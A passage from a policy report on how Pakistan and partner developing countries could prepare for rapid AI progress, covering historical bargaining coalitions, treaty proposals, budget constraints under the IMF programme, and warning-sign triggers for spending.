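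They took encouragement from the Arab oil exporters, who had just shown that producers of a raw material could force rich countries to pay far more for it. At a meeting in Algiers in February 1975, the group pledged to raise its share of the world economy from 7% to 25%.

The historian Nils Gilman, in an essay reprinted in Seattle DSA's *The New International Economic Order* (2019), identifies two mistakes by the countries that sought this new order. They overestimated their leverage from commodities such as copper and coffee, which rich economies could cut back on more easily than oil. They also overestimated their unity, since high oil prices threatened importers with ruin while exporters grew rich and lost interest in sharing the world's wealth. He also thinks the countries never agreed on what they ultimately wanted.

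Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, used these divisions. According to *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization*, he and his colleagues expressed sympathy with the group's aims while working to split it and block the demands they feared most. Hardly any of the programme took effect. A fund to stabilise commodity prices shrank from a proposed $6 billion to $750 million and did not come into being until 1989. The declaration's supporters also reaffirmed a minimum target for foreign aid, but *A Bleak Future 50 Years after the New International Economic Non-order?* (Chowdhury, 2024) lists it among the failed promises.

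### COVAX and the pandemic agreement

COVAX was a scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines jointly. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, helped to run it. By September 2020 the scheme covered 156 economies, including 64 richer ones that had just signed up, according to CEPI's *Boost for global response to COVID-19* (2020). By backing many vaccines at once, members would insure themselves against the failure of any one.

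Rich members also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead of COVAX in the queue. COVAX relied on one company, the Serum Institute of India, for much of its early supply. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted large exports. By mid-May COVAX had shipped about 65 million doses instead of the 170 million it had planned, and the Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

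COVAX eventually delivered two billion vaccine doses to 146 countries (CEPI, 2025), but it had planned to deliver that many by the end of 2021 and had delivered less than half by then. Pakistan received its first 1.2 million COVAX doses in May 2021. China had given Pakistan half a million doses of its own vaccine three months earlier, and then sold it millions more.

Governments have since tried to settle the terms before the next pandemic. They adopted a WHO agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the hardest part, on exchanging pathogens for vaccines, to an annex. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic production available to WHO, at least half of it free. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready.

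The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was due in May 2026. Governments are now aiming for May 2027, after another round of talks in November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September they had still not agreed on which laboratories and databases would take part, or on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that delay could put the process at risk.

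### When coalitions succeed

| | Flu viruses | HIV drugs | Economic order | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the other side needs | Fresh samples | Consent to trade talks | Only oil | Little |
| Few defectors | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| A legal forum | WHO | WTO | UN, without binding force | Contracts only |
| A rival supplier | Baxter, a weak one | Indian drug makers | None | China, outside the scheme |
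| Delivery before the peak | No | Too late for millions | Never | No |

A rival supplier looks like the most important of these conditions, though four famous cases can't prove it. The drug coalition, which won the most, had a rival supplier already making the product. The declaration would have been far less useful if nobody had been able to use the licences.

The flu case shows that a bargaining asset has to keep its value. Flu viruses mutate, so vaccine makers can learn little about this year's strain from last year's sample, and Indonesia could withhold new samples every month. An asset is worth much less if the other side can copy it once and keep the copy.

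Small coalitions are also easier to hold together. Suppose that a threat works only if every member sticks to it, and that each has a 95% chance of doing so, whatever the others do. The chance that all members hold firm is 0.95⁵, or 77%, in a coalition of five, but only 2% in a coalition of 77. A large group is still useful for passing a resolution, where a few defectors do no harm.

### What middle-income countries could withhold

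| Asset | What the other side could use instead | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Richer customers | None |
| Copper and nickel | Higher bids, other materials | Weeks to months |
| Electricity | Sites in the Gulf or North America | Two to three years |
| Data | Existing copies, paid speakers | Days to months |
| UN votes | A smaller group of states | None, unless a treaty needs nearly everyone |
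| Consent to chip inspections | Intelligence, sanctions, tracking built into chips | Uncertain |

The markets include many people but little spending. If twenty governments each spent $6.6 million a year, the price of a service for 50,000 Pakistani officials, their combined spending would be $132 million, while five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Private users matter more, since companies that hope to earn money from them later won't want to lose hundreds of millions of them to Chinese rivals. But no government could easily stop its citizens from using the best model available.

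A copper cartel would have little leverage over AI companies. By one common industry estimate, a data centre needs about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At $12,000 a tonne, that costs $324,000, or less than 1% of the $37.5 million it takes to build and equip a megawatt. If a cartel tripled the price, AI companies would barely notice, while Pakistan would pay more for every transformer and cable it imports. Oil price rises split the Group of 77 in the same way, by hurting the members that imported oil. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, but data centres can use nickel-free batteries. The metals that chipmakers would struggle to replace, such as gallium, come mostly from China.

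Countries with spare electricity compete with each other to sell it. Most public text in Urdu or Swahili is already on the internet, and developers have copied it. Speech and medical records are scarcer, but a company can pay people to record or write new material. Information about how the company's models behave in local hospitals, courts and scams goes out of date, so the company has to keep collecting it.

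Inspections may be the most valuable asset on the list. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can restrain AI development only if they know where the chips are. Pressure or force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to cooperate, but tracking would become infeasible if such states hid enough chips. The United States already wants to know whether chips sold to Asia end up with Chinese companies. So a group of chip-importing countries can offer inspections that the United States needs every year.

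### Modular sovereignty and pooled purchasing

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes that middle powers pursue "modular sovereignty". They would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each would control how it used the results. Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about security and legal control as well as price.

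The most practical part is a promise to buy, in which each government would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories and open its tenders to suppliers from the other members. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, and 1% of that is twice the €10 billion in public money on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". Companies could borrow against these orders, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards and pilot schemes but no serious competitor to the American companies.

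The plan would offer Pakistan little. Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute, and the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. If Pakistan put $10 million into a $300 billion project with a million accelerators, its share would be about 33 accelerators. Brookings names India as a possible later member, along with Canada, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries. The schedule is also slow for a takeoff, since Japan's project, a partner in the plan, expects its model for robots around fiscal year 2030.

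Poorer countries could still copy the purchasing idea on a smaller scale. Ten governments buying together would spend $66 million a year, and a 20% discount would save each of them about $1.3 million. Better contract terms would matter more than the savings. A supplier that would refuse Pakistan's cut-off clauses might accept them from ten countries. The supplier might also offer the largest member a cheaper deal to leave the group, so the group should sign one contract that gives every member the best price any of them gets.

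The group would have to present itself carefully. Brookings notes that the American draft letter against joining "duplicative initiatives" was broad enough to cover groups with no link to China. A shared contract would look less like a rival organisation than a new body with a secretariat would.

### Sharing the profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford, suggested that AI companies make a binding commitment in advance to give away part of any profit above a certain share of world output. The commitment costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, so the best time to ask for it is before the profits arrive.

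World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company had to pay 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output ($120 billion to $1.2 trillion), and 20% of any profits above that. With a profit of $2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, it would owe about $171 billion. If that were divided equally among the world's people, Pakistan would get about $5 billion, slightly more than it earns from IT exports. With a profit of $1 trillion, the company would owe only $8.8 billion, and Pakistan would get about $260 million.

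No frontier company is known to have signed such a clause. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence for the benefit of all. In October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and protection against AI risks. These commitments could do a lot of good, but they don't entitle any foreign government to anything.

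Another weakness is timing, since Pakistani programmers might lose their clients two years before any company reached the threshold. A promise of computing time or free models for clinics would be smaller, but companies could start fulfilling it immediately.

### Treaties to slow or check frontier development

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would check that countries regulate frontier AI properly and would also spread the benefits of the technology. Under a second agreement, only countries that passed the agency's checks could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

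Pakistan would have mixed feelings about the nuclear parallel. It has belonged to the IAEA since 1957 and has often sat on its board. But neither Pakistan nor India has ever signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for Belfield's chip agreement. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India, but not Pakistan, from their main restriction. Pakistani diplomats would want a guarantee that the chip rules applied equally to both countries.

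*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that might later admit other states. Most states would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions could pressure the rest to join.

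The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. The 96 accelerators in Pakistan's fallback service come to six times that limit. Inspectors would need to visit, but the service could continue because the draft allows people to keep using existing models.

A halt would benefit Pakistan more than its small role in the plan suggests. Its stored models would stop falling further behind, and its exporters would have years to adjust instead of months. It would also lose whatever future models might have done for medicine or farming. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, so Pakistan shouldn't plan on a halt. It could still publicly offer to accept inspections in return for a vote. Belfield's plan could give it a vote on a board like the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers no such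 vote at the start.

### When AI moves faster than diplomats

Bargaining together may be too slow. The flu talks took more than four years. If AI progress doubled in speed, that time would contain more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Non-frontier states could also lose bargaining power during the talks, because better models may need less foreign data and a government that believes it is about to gain a decisive lead will care less about votes at the United Nations.

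The objection is largely right about comprehensive treaties, but the Doha campaign, which had a narrow demand and a fixed deadline, took only seven months. The danger of delay is also a reason to accept a smaller deal sooner. If a group's bargaining power halves every year, a deal that would be worth $100 million a year at today's bargaining power will be worth $25 million a year after two years of talks, so the group would do better to accept $40 million a year now. Barnett similarly argues that governments in general should act while acting is still easy, because some changes, such as the release of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

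Agreements made early need automatic triggers, so that nobody has to negotiate in the middle of a crisis. The flu contracts work this way, because the donation is a percentage of whatever the factory makes. An AI agreement could have triggers like these:

- If a government order cuts off foreign users, named hospitals and power companies keep their service for 180 days.
- If an outside evaluator finds that frontier progress has doubled in speed for six months, the members' reserved share of computing time rises from 2% to 5%.
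- If a company's yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output, payments begin.

States would argue over the second trigger, because METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3. The agreement should name the evaluator and the index, and its members should accept that both will sometimes be wrong.

A trigger is also no use if a government forbids the company to comply. COVAX had contracts with the Serum Institute, but India stopped the exports. The safest clause is one the supplier has already carried out, by installing servers or paying money into an account that the members control. The 2011 flu paper similarly favored paying for vaccine factories in poorer countries, where 11 projects had begun by 2010, over negotiating for a share of other people's vaccine.

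### Partners and a first request

Pakistan should start with four partners that share its problems and bring something it lacks:

- **Indonesia** is a fellow founder of WAICO, has a large market, and now needs American licences for advanced chips.
- **Bangladesh** depends on garment exports and remittances, so it would suffer from many of the same shocks.
- **The Philippines** has more to lose from AI in call centres than almost anyone, and belongs to Pax Silica.
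- **Kenya** has a seat in the network of AI safety institutes.

With Pakistan, they have roughly 870 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. None of them would have to leave a bloc to sign a shared request. India would add more weight than the other four together, but a formal partnership is unlikely while its relations with Pakistan are poor. Pakistan could still send India the text so that India can make the same request separately. The two countries supported the same paper on drug patents in 2001.

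The states should first request the exemption from American export orders that Pakistan would struggle to win alone. Each country would name 40 institutions, made up of hospitals, power companies, water utilities and cyber-defence teams, for a total of 200. The exemption would let them keep using American AI for at least 180 days after an order, and the American government would let their security staff apply for restricted models such as Mythos on the same terms as American security staff. If each institution used $50,000 worth of AI a year, the total would be $10 million, so the suppliers would have little reason to object.

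In return, the five would keep a register of every site with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors check that the chips were still there and see who was renting them. A hundred inspections a year at $30,000 each would cost $3 million annually. Washington would get help against chip smuggling in countries where it has little oversight. It may need that help less once chips can report their own location, which is a good reason to make the offer soon.

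The American government could break its promise in an emergency, so the five should also ask China for one, limited to open-weight models. China would agree not to restrict the use of models the five had already downloaded, and to keep supplying security fixes for them. The group could present both requests at the UN's next global dialogue on AI governance, due in New York in 2027. If the Americans refused, the five could still use the same list of 200 institutions to decide who gets priority on their own fallback servers.

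## Setting the order of spending and the signals for changing course

Pakistan's part in a joint request to Washington would take little more than its diplomats' time. At home, the government has to fund servers, engineers and training courses from one small budget, and some of these would be useless if AI progressed slowly or a supplier cut off access. It therefore has to decide what to buy first and write down what evidence would change its plans.

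### A shrinking programme

Pakistan's IT ministry proposed a National AI Ecosystem Development Programme costing $1 billion between 2026 and 2031. The ministry asked for Rs28.8 billion for the first year, according to Business Recorder's *Digital push*. ProPakistani's *Govt’s Flagship Rs. 283 Billion AI Program Gets Just Rs. 1 Billion* (2026) reports that the draft budget offered Rs1 billion. The final allocation was Rs185 million (about $670,000), according to APP's *Govt allocates over Rs 19.58 bln for IT division in PSDP*, and at that yearly rate the full programme would take more than 1,500 years to fund.

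The IT division's whole development budget is Rs19.58 billion ($70 million), or 1.7% of the Rs1.126 trillion federal total reported by Bilal (2026) in *PSDP Remains at Rs. 1.126 Trillion as Proposed Rs. 200 Billion Hike*. More than half of the division's budget goes to technology parks in Islamabad and Karachi. The new AI programme, an older AI initiative and a cybersecurity project share just over Rs1 billion. Unfinished projects also get funding before new ones. ProPakistani's *Govt Sets Aside Rs. 16.29 Billion for IT Parks, AI and Startups* (2026) puts the total cost of the division's ongoing projects at Rs79.79 billion, almost five times what they get this year.

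In late June, planning officials sent a much smaller version of the AI programme to the cabinet-level committee that approves large projects. Pakistan Today's *CDWP Approves Rs34.74b Projects, Sends Rs431b to ECNEC* (2026) puts the cost at Rs13 billion, for feasibility studies and implementation planning. Four months later, a minister still described the programme to the Senate as "upcoming", according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026).

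The plan below assumes a fixed budget of Rs13 billion (about $47 million). Consultants could easily spend that much on studies without producing anything that works.

### What the IMF programme allows

The agreement the IMF (2026) announced in October requires this year's budget to run an underlying primary surplus of 2% of GDP, meaning that revenue must exceed non-interest spending by that much. The AI plan would hardly affect the surplus, since its most expensive year would cost about Rs6.8 billion, or 0.005% of GDP.

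Emergency payments are a bigger problem. Six months of support for 300,000 freelancers would cost 0.06% of GDP, which the government could probably find elsewhere in the budget. Paying 15 million families would cost 0.28%, or about a seventh of the required surplus. The IMF's advice on fuel subsidies suggests it would want any support to be temporary, targeted through existing social programmes and paid for within the current budget. Pakistan should ask now for a clause that automatically lowers the surplus target if service exports collapse. Talks on a successor to the present programme, which ends in October 2027, would be a good time to settle this.

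The programme restricts some incentives that data-centre investors often ask for. Pakistan must amend its technology-zone law by the end of June 2027 to phase out tax incentives, according to the news site Nukta, and ProPakistani (2026) reports that all of them must end by 2035. The Standard (2026) lists a power-tariff adjustment due on 15 January 2027 to keep prices in line with costs. A special deal for one data centre could put the next IMF payment at risk. That payment, which the IMF's board will consider on 11 December, is worth $1.2 billion, according to Dunya News' *Aurangzeb briefs IMF on economic performance ahead of $1.2b loan review* (2026). This is about 26 times the cost of the whole AI plan.

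Even money in the budget may never reach a project, and a new AI team would be much easier to cut than a hospital. The IMF's *Third Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2026) reports that the government beat its surplus target in the first half of 2025–26 mainly by holding back spending. Rana (2026), in *IMF talks begin with reform gaps*, reports that health and education spending fell Rs370 billion short of its target, 28 times this plan's budget.

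### Who has the authority

Pakistan's national AI policy makes an AI Council responsible for carrying it out. The IT minister chairs the council, and a small unit in the same ministry does the daily work. The Ministry of IT & Telecom lists senior officials from planning, science, higher education and the provinces as council members, but nobody from the finance ministry, the foreign ministry or the State Bank. The council could therefore see a warning sign without having the power to release money, contact Washington or support the rupee.

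The policy's action plan gives each target a deadline and a lead agency but no cost. Of the first 24 targets, three were due in 2025 and 18 in 2026. The policy aims to train a million people by 2027, but at its own rate of 200,000 a year, the training would take until 2030.

Ministers also change often. Pakistan had eight finance ministers between August 2018 and March 2024. Programmes with their own law last longer. Parliament gave the Benazir Income Support Programme, the country's main cash-transfer scheme, a legal basis in 2010, and it has continued under several governments. The government made the 2020 emergency payments under the name Ehsaas. That name went out of use after the government fell in 2022, but the older programme kept paying families.

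The Pakistan Digital Authority has a legal basis too. OECD's *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026) says it can set AI standards and review digital projects before approval, but warns of limited capacity and unclear overlaps with other regulators. The authority should check the warning signs every month and the finance secretary should control the reserve fund, regardless of who is IT minister.

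### Three futures

The table compares the main options if AI progress stays slow, if it speeds up and Pakistan keeps its access to frontier models, and if it speeds up and Pakistan loses access.

| Action | Slow progress | Fast, with access | Fast, without access | Can Pakistan undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and patching critical software | Pays | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| Core team of 100 specialists | Pays | Pays | Pays | Yes, after three years |
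| Fallback servers and stored models | Pays | Pays | Pays most | Mostly, by reselling the servers |
| Short courses for existing workers | Pays | Pays | Pays a little | No, but the sums are small |
| Advance list for emergency payments | Little use | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| New AI doctorates abroad | Pays | Mostly wasted | Mostly wasted | No |
| Prepaid frontier-model contracts | Little use | Pays | Wasted | No |
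| Exemption from American export orders | Little use | Little use | Pays if Washington honours it | Yes |
| Ten-year guarantee to a data centre | Wasted | Might pay | Wasted | No |
| Joining one bloc and leaving the other | Little use | Pays if that side leads | Mostly wasted | Barely |

The first four measures should come first because they are worth having however AI develops. The fallback servers are worth their cost even if progress is slow, because they do routine work more cheaply than a frontier model would. The advance list and the request for an exemption might never matter, but they cost almost nothing.

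Pakistan needs much better evidence for an action it can't undo than for one it can. If the government waits six months before guaranteeing a data centre's income and the deal still looks good, it has lost only six months, whereas signing now would commit it to ten years of payments even if the deal looks bad by then.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Nobody can say with confidence how likely each future is, but minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it delivers than the best plan for that future. A state using the rule works out each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

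Suppose the government can spend its $47 million on ordinary digital services, on subsidies for a data centre, or on the mix of preparations described here. The figures below are invented and show the net benefit over two years, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, with access | Fast, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Data-centre subsidy | −30 | 200 | −40 |
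| Mixed preparation | 25 | 120 | 250 |

The best results in the three futures are 60, 200 and 250. Subtracting each plan's result from these gives its regrets.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, with access | Fast, without access | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 0 | 140 | 240 | 240 |
| Data-centre subsidy | 90 | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| Mixed preparation | 35 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Mixed preparation wins, although it is the best plan in only one of the three futures.

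A weakness of the rule is that adding a bad plan to the list can change which of the other plans it selects. Suppose a fourth plan would earn $280 million if progress were slow and lose $280 million otherwise. Its largest regret would be $530 million, so the rule would never select it. But its gain in the slow future would raise the largest regret of mixed preparation to $255 million, while that of digital services would stay at $240 million. The rule would then select digital services instead of mixed preparation.

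Officials should therefore check the answer with rough probabilities. If the two fast futures are equally likely, digital services beat mixed preparation only when the chance of slow progress is above 81%. The data-centre subsidy is harder to defend because, even if a takeoff were certain, it would need a 78% chance of continued access. Someone who strongly believes Pakistan will keep its access could reasonably disagree with the plan, but would have to explain what happened in June 2026.

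### A schedule for 24 months

Pakistan's fiscal year starts in July, so anything that needs new money has to be in the budget parliament passes in June. This schedule runs from January 2027 to December 2028.

| When | What | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Lists, drills, stored models and language tests | $0.3 million |
| January–June 2027 | 96 rented accelerators as a temporary fallback | $0.8 million |
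| From July 2027 | Twelve fallback servers and their electricity | $5.6 million |
| From July 2027 | Core team of 100 | $15.5 million |
| From July 2027 | Safety institute, apart from staff in the core team | $1.8 million |
| From July 2027 | Cyber reserve of 200 remote workers | $0.9 million |
| From July 2027 | Short courses for 300,000 existing workers | $10.5 million |
| After a warning sign | Reserve fund | $11.4 million |
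| Total | | $46.8 million |

In the first 90 days:

- Every ministry lists its servers and its uses of frontier models, and National CERT runs the first patching drill.
- Engineers store the best open-weight models in two cities. Most of the models that Bilal lists for the state telecom corporation's new service are smaller or older ones.
- National CERT applies for access to Mythos.
- The State Bank repeats its stress test, settles how much freelancers earn, and starts asking them for consent to emergency payments.
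- A university tests three current models in Urdu, Pashto and Sindhi.
- The National Command Authority puts its rule on human control of nuclear weapons in writing.

Pakistan also chairs the G-24 in 2027, a group that coordinates developing countries' positions at the IMF and World Bank. Dunya News reports plans for a technical meeting in Islamabad in early February. Pakistan could use the meeting to propose a credit line for countries that lose service exports to AI, on terms that lenders couldn't withdraw in a crisis.

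The temporary fallback would cost about Rs230 million, around a third of this year's two AI allocations. It matters because a takeoff might start before July. A separate Rs7.93 billion data-centre project, which planning officials sent to the cabinet-level committee alongside the AI programme, could later house the permanent servers if it gets final approval.

The first full year would cost about $25 million, or 35% of the IT division's current development budget. Slowing the technology parks would free some of that, but Korean loans help pay for both parks, and the ministry can't simply spend that loan money on something else. If the finance ministry releases only half of the $46.8 million, the government should keep the servers and the drills, cancel the courses, reduce the core team to 60, and take the remaining $6.7 million from the reserve fund.

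A state should wait for a warning sign before subsidising the rental of up to 1,000 accelerators, hosting a large foreign-owned data centre, or making the emergency payments, which would need money from outside this plan.

### How triggers have worked elsewhere

No government is known to have tested a plan for an AI takeoff in practice. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which officials can use to test policies. But the scenarios don't commit any department to act at a set threshold. Disasters and epidemics provide better evidence.

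The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017. If an outbreak passed set thresholds, investors would lose some of their money and poor countries would receive it. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing, partly because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. They did pay $196 million for Covid-19. But the rules required a 12-week wait, and the money became available only in April 2020, after much of the world had locked down.

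In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) was quick to declare a flu pandemic, but it judged by how widely the virus had spread when it should have judged by how dangerous it was. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, vaccinated fewer than six million people, and cancelled 50 million doses the following January. In January 2020 the WHO declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus, but most governments had not tied any action to such a declaration, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month.

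The response to floods in Bangladesh in July 2020 went better. The United Nations had arranged the money and set two triggers in advance. A ten-day forecast started the preparations, and a five-day forecast released the cash. Families received about $53 each before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that families who got the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

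Flood forecasters have decades of river records, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeoff. Pakistan should copy the two thresholds but treat its own numbers as guesses and revise them every six months.

### Six warning signs

| Sign and source | Get ready when | Act when | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress (METR, Epoch AI) | One developer reaches twice the old pace | All developers together reach it in two estimates three months apart | Review spending every quarter and sign no contract longer than two years |
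| Developers' own thresholds (safety reports, share filings) | One developer says it has met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration | A second does, or the first has observed the speed-up and not just expected it | Make offers to emigrants who are willing to return |
| Gap between internal and public models (outside evaluators, partner institutes) | Three months | Six months, or a developer withholds a finished model from foreigners for 90 days | Apply for restricted access and assume that attackers have better tools |
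| Export orders (American and Chinese governments, suppliers) | A government publishes a draft | An order affects Pakistani users | Switch to the fallback within an hour |
| Service exports (State Bank, safety institute) | Models' success on private freelance tests rises 20 points in six months | Three months' IT exports are 15% lower than a year earlier | Start emergency payments |
| Speed of cyberattacks (National CERT) | Attackers exploit a flaw within a week of its fix | They do so within 24 hours, twice in 90 days | Disconnect unpatched critical systems |

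Four of the six signals have already reached the first threshold. The evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the company's own declaration, China's draft export controls, and the attacks on decoy servers within five days of the PHP fixes. The work planned for the first 90 days should therefore start now.

The gap between internal and public models is the hardest to measure, because outsiders depend on what companies disclose. Export figures are reliable but slow. If exports began to fall in January, three months of data showing the fall would not be available until late April.

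Official export targets are a poor guide. The government wants $7.3 billion in IT exports this year, 59% more than last year, according to Nukta. At the pace of July to October, exports will reach about $5.2 billion. Missing the target by $2 billion would not be evidence of AI's effect, because exports would still have grown by 13%.

Some alarms will be false. If each of the six signs has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, and these are independent, the chance of at least one is 47% and the chance of two or more is 11%. One sign should therefore be enough for cheap actions that the government can reverse, such as switching models or calling emigrants. Spending more than $5 million from the reserve fund should require two signs. Emergency payments are an exception, since a 15% fall in exports would hurt people whether or not AI had caused it.

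Officials who fear blame for a false alarm may also wait too long. The rules should make action the default once a sign reaches its second threshold. The prime minister could stop the action within 48 hours, but only by giving parliament the reasons in writing. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) reports that the AI programme already includes a "strategic funding window" for swift responses. That would be a sensible place for the $11.4 million, provided the government publishes the release rules before depositing the money.
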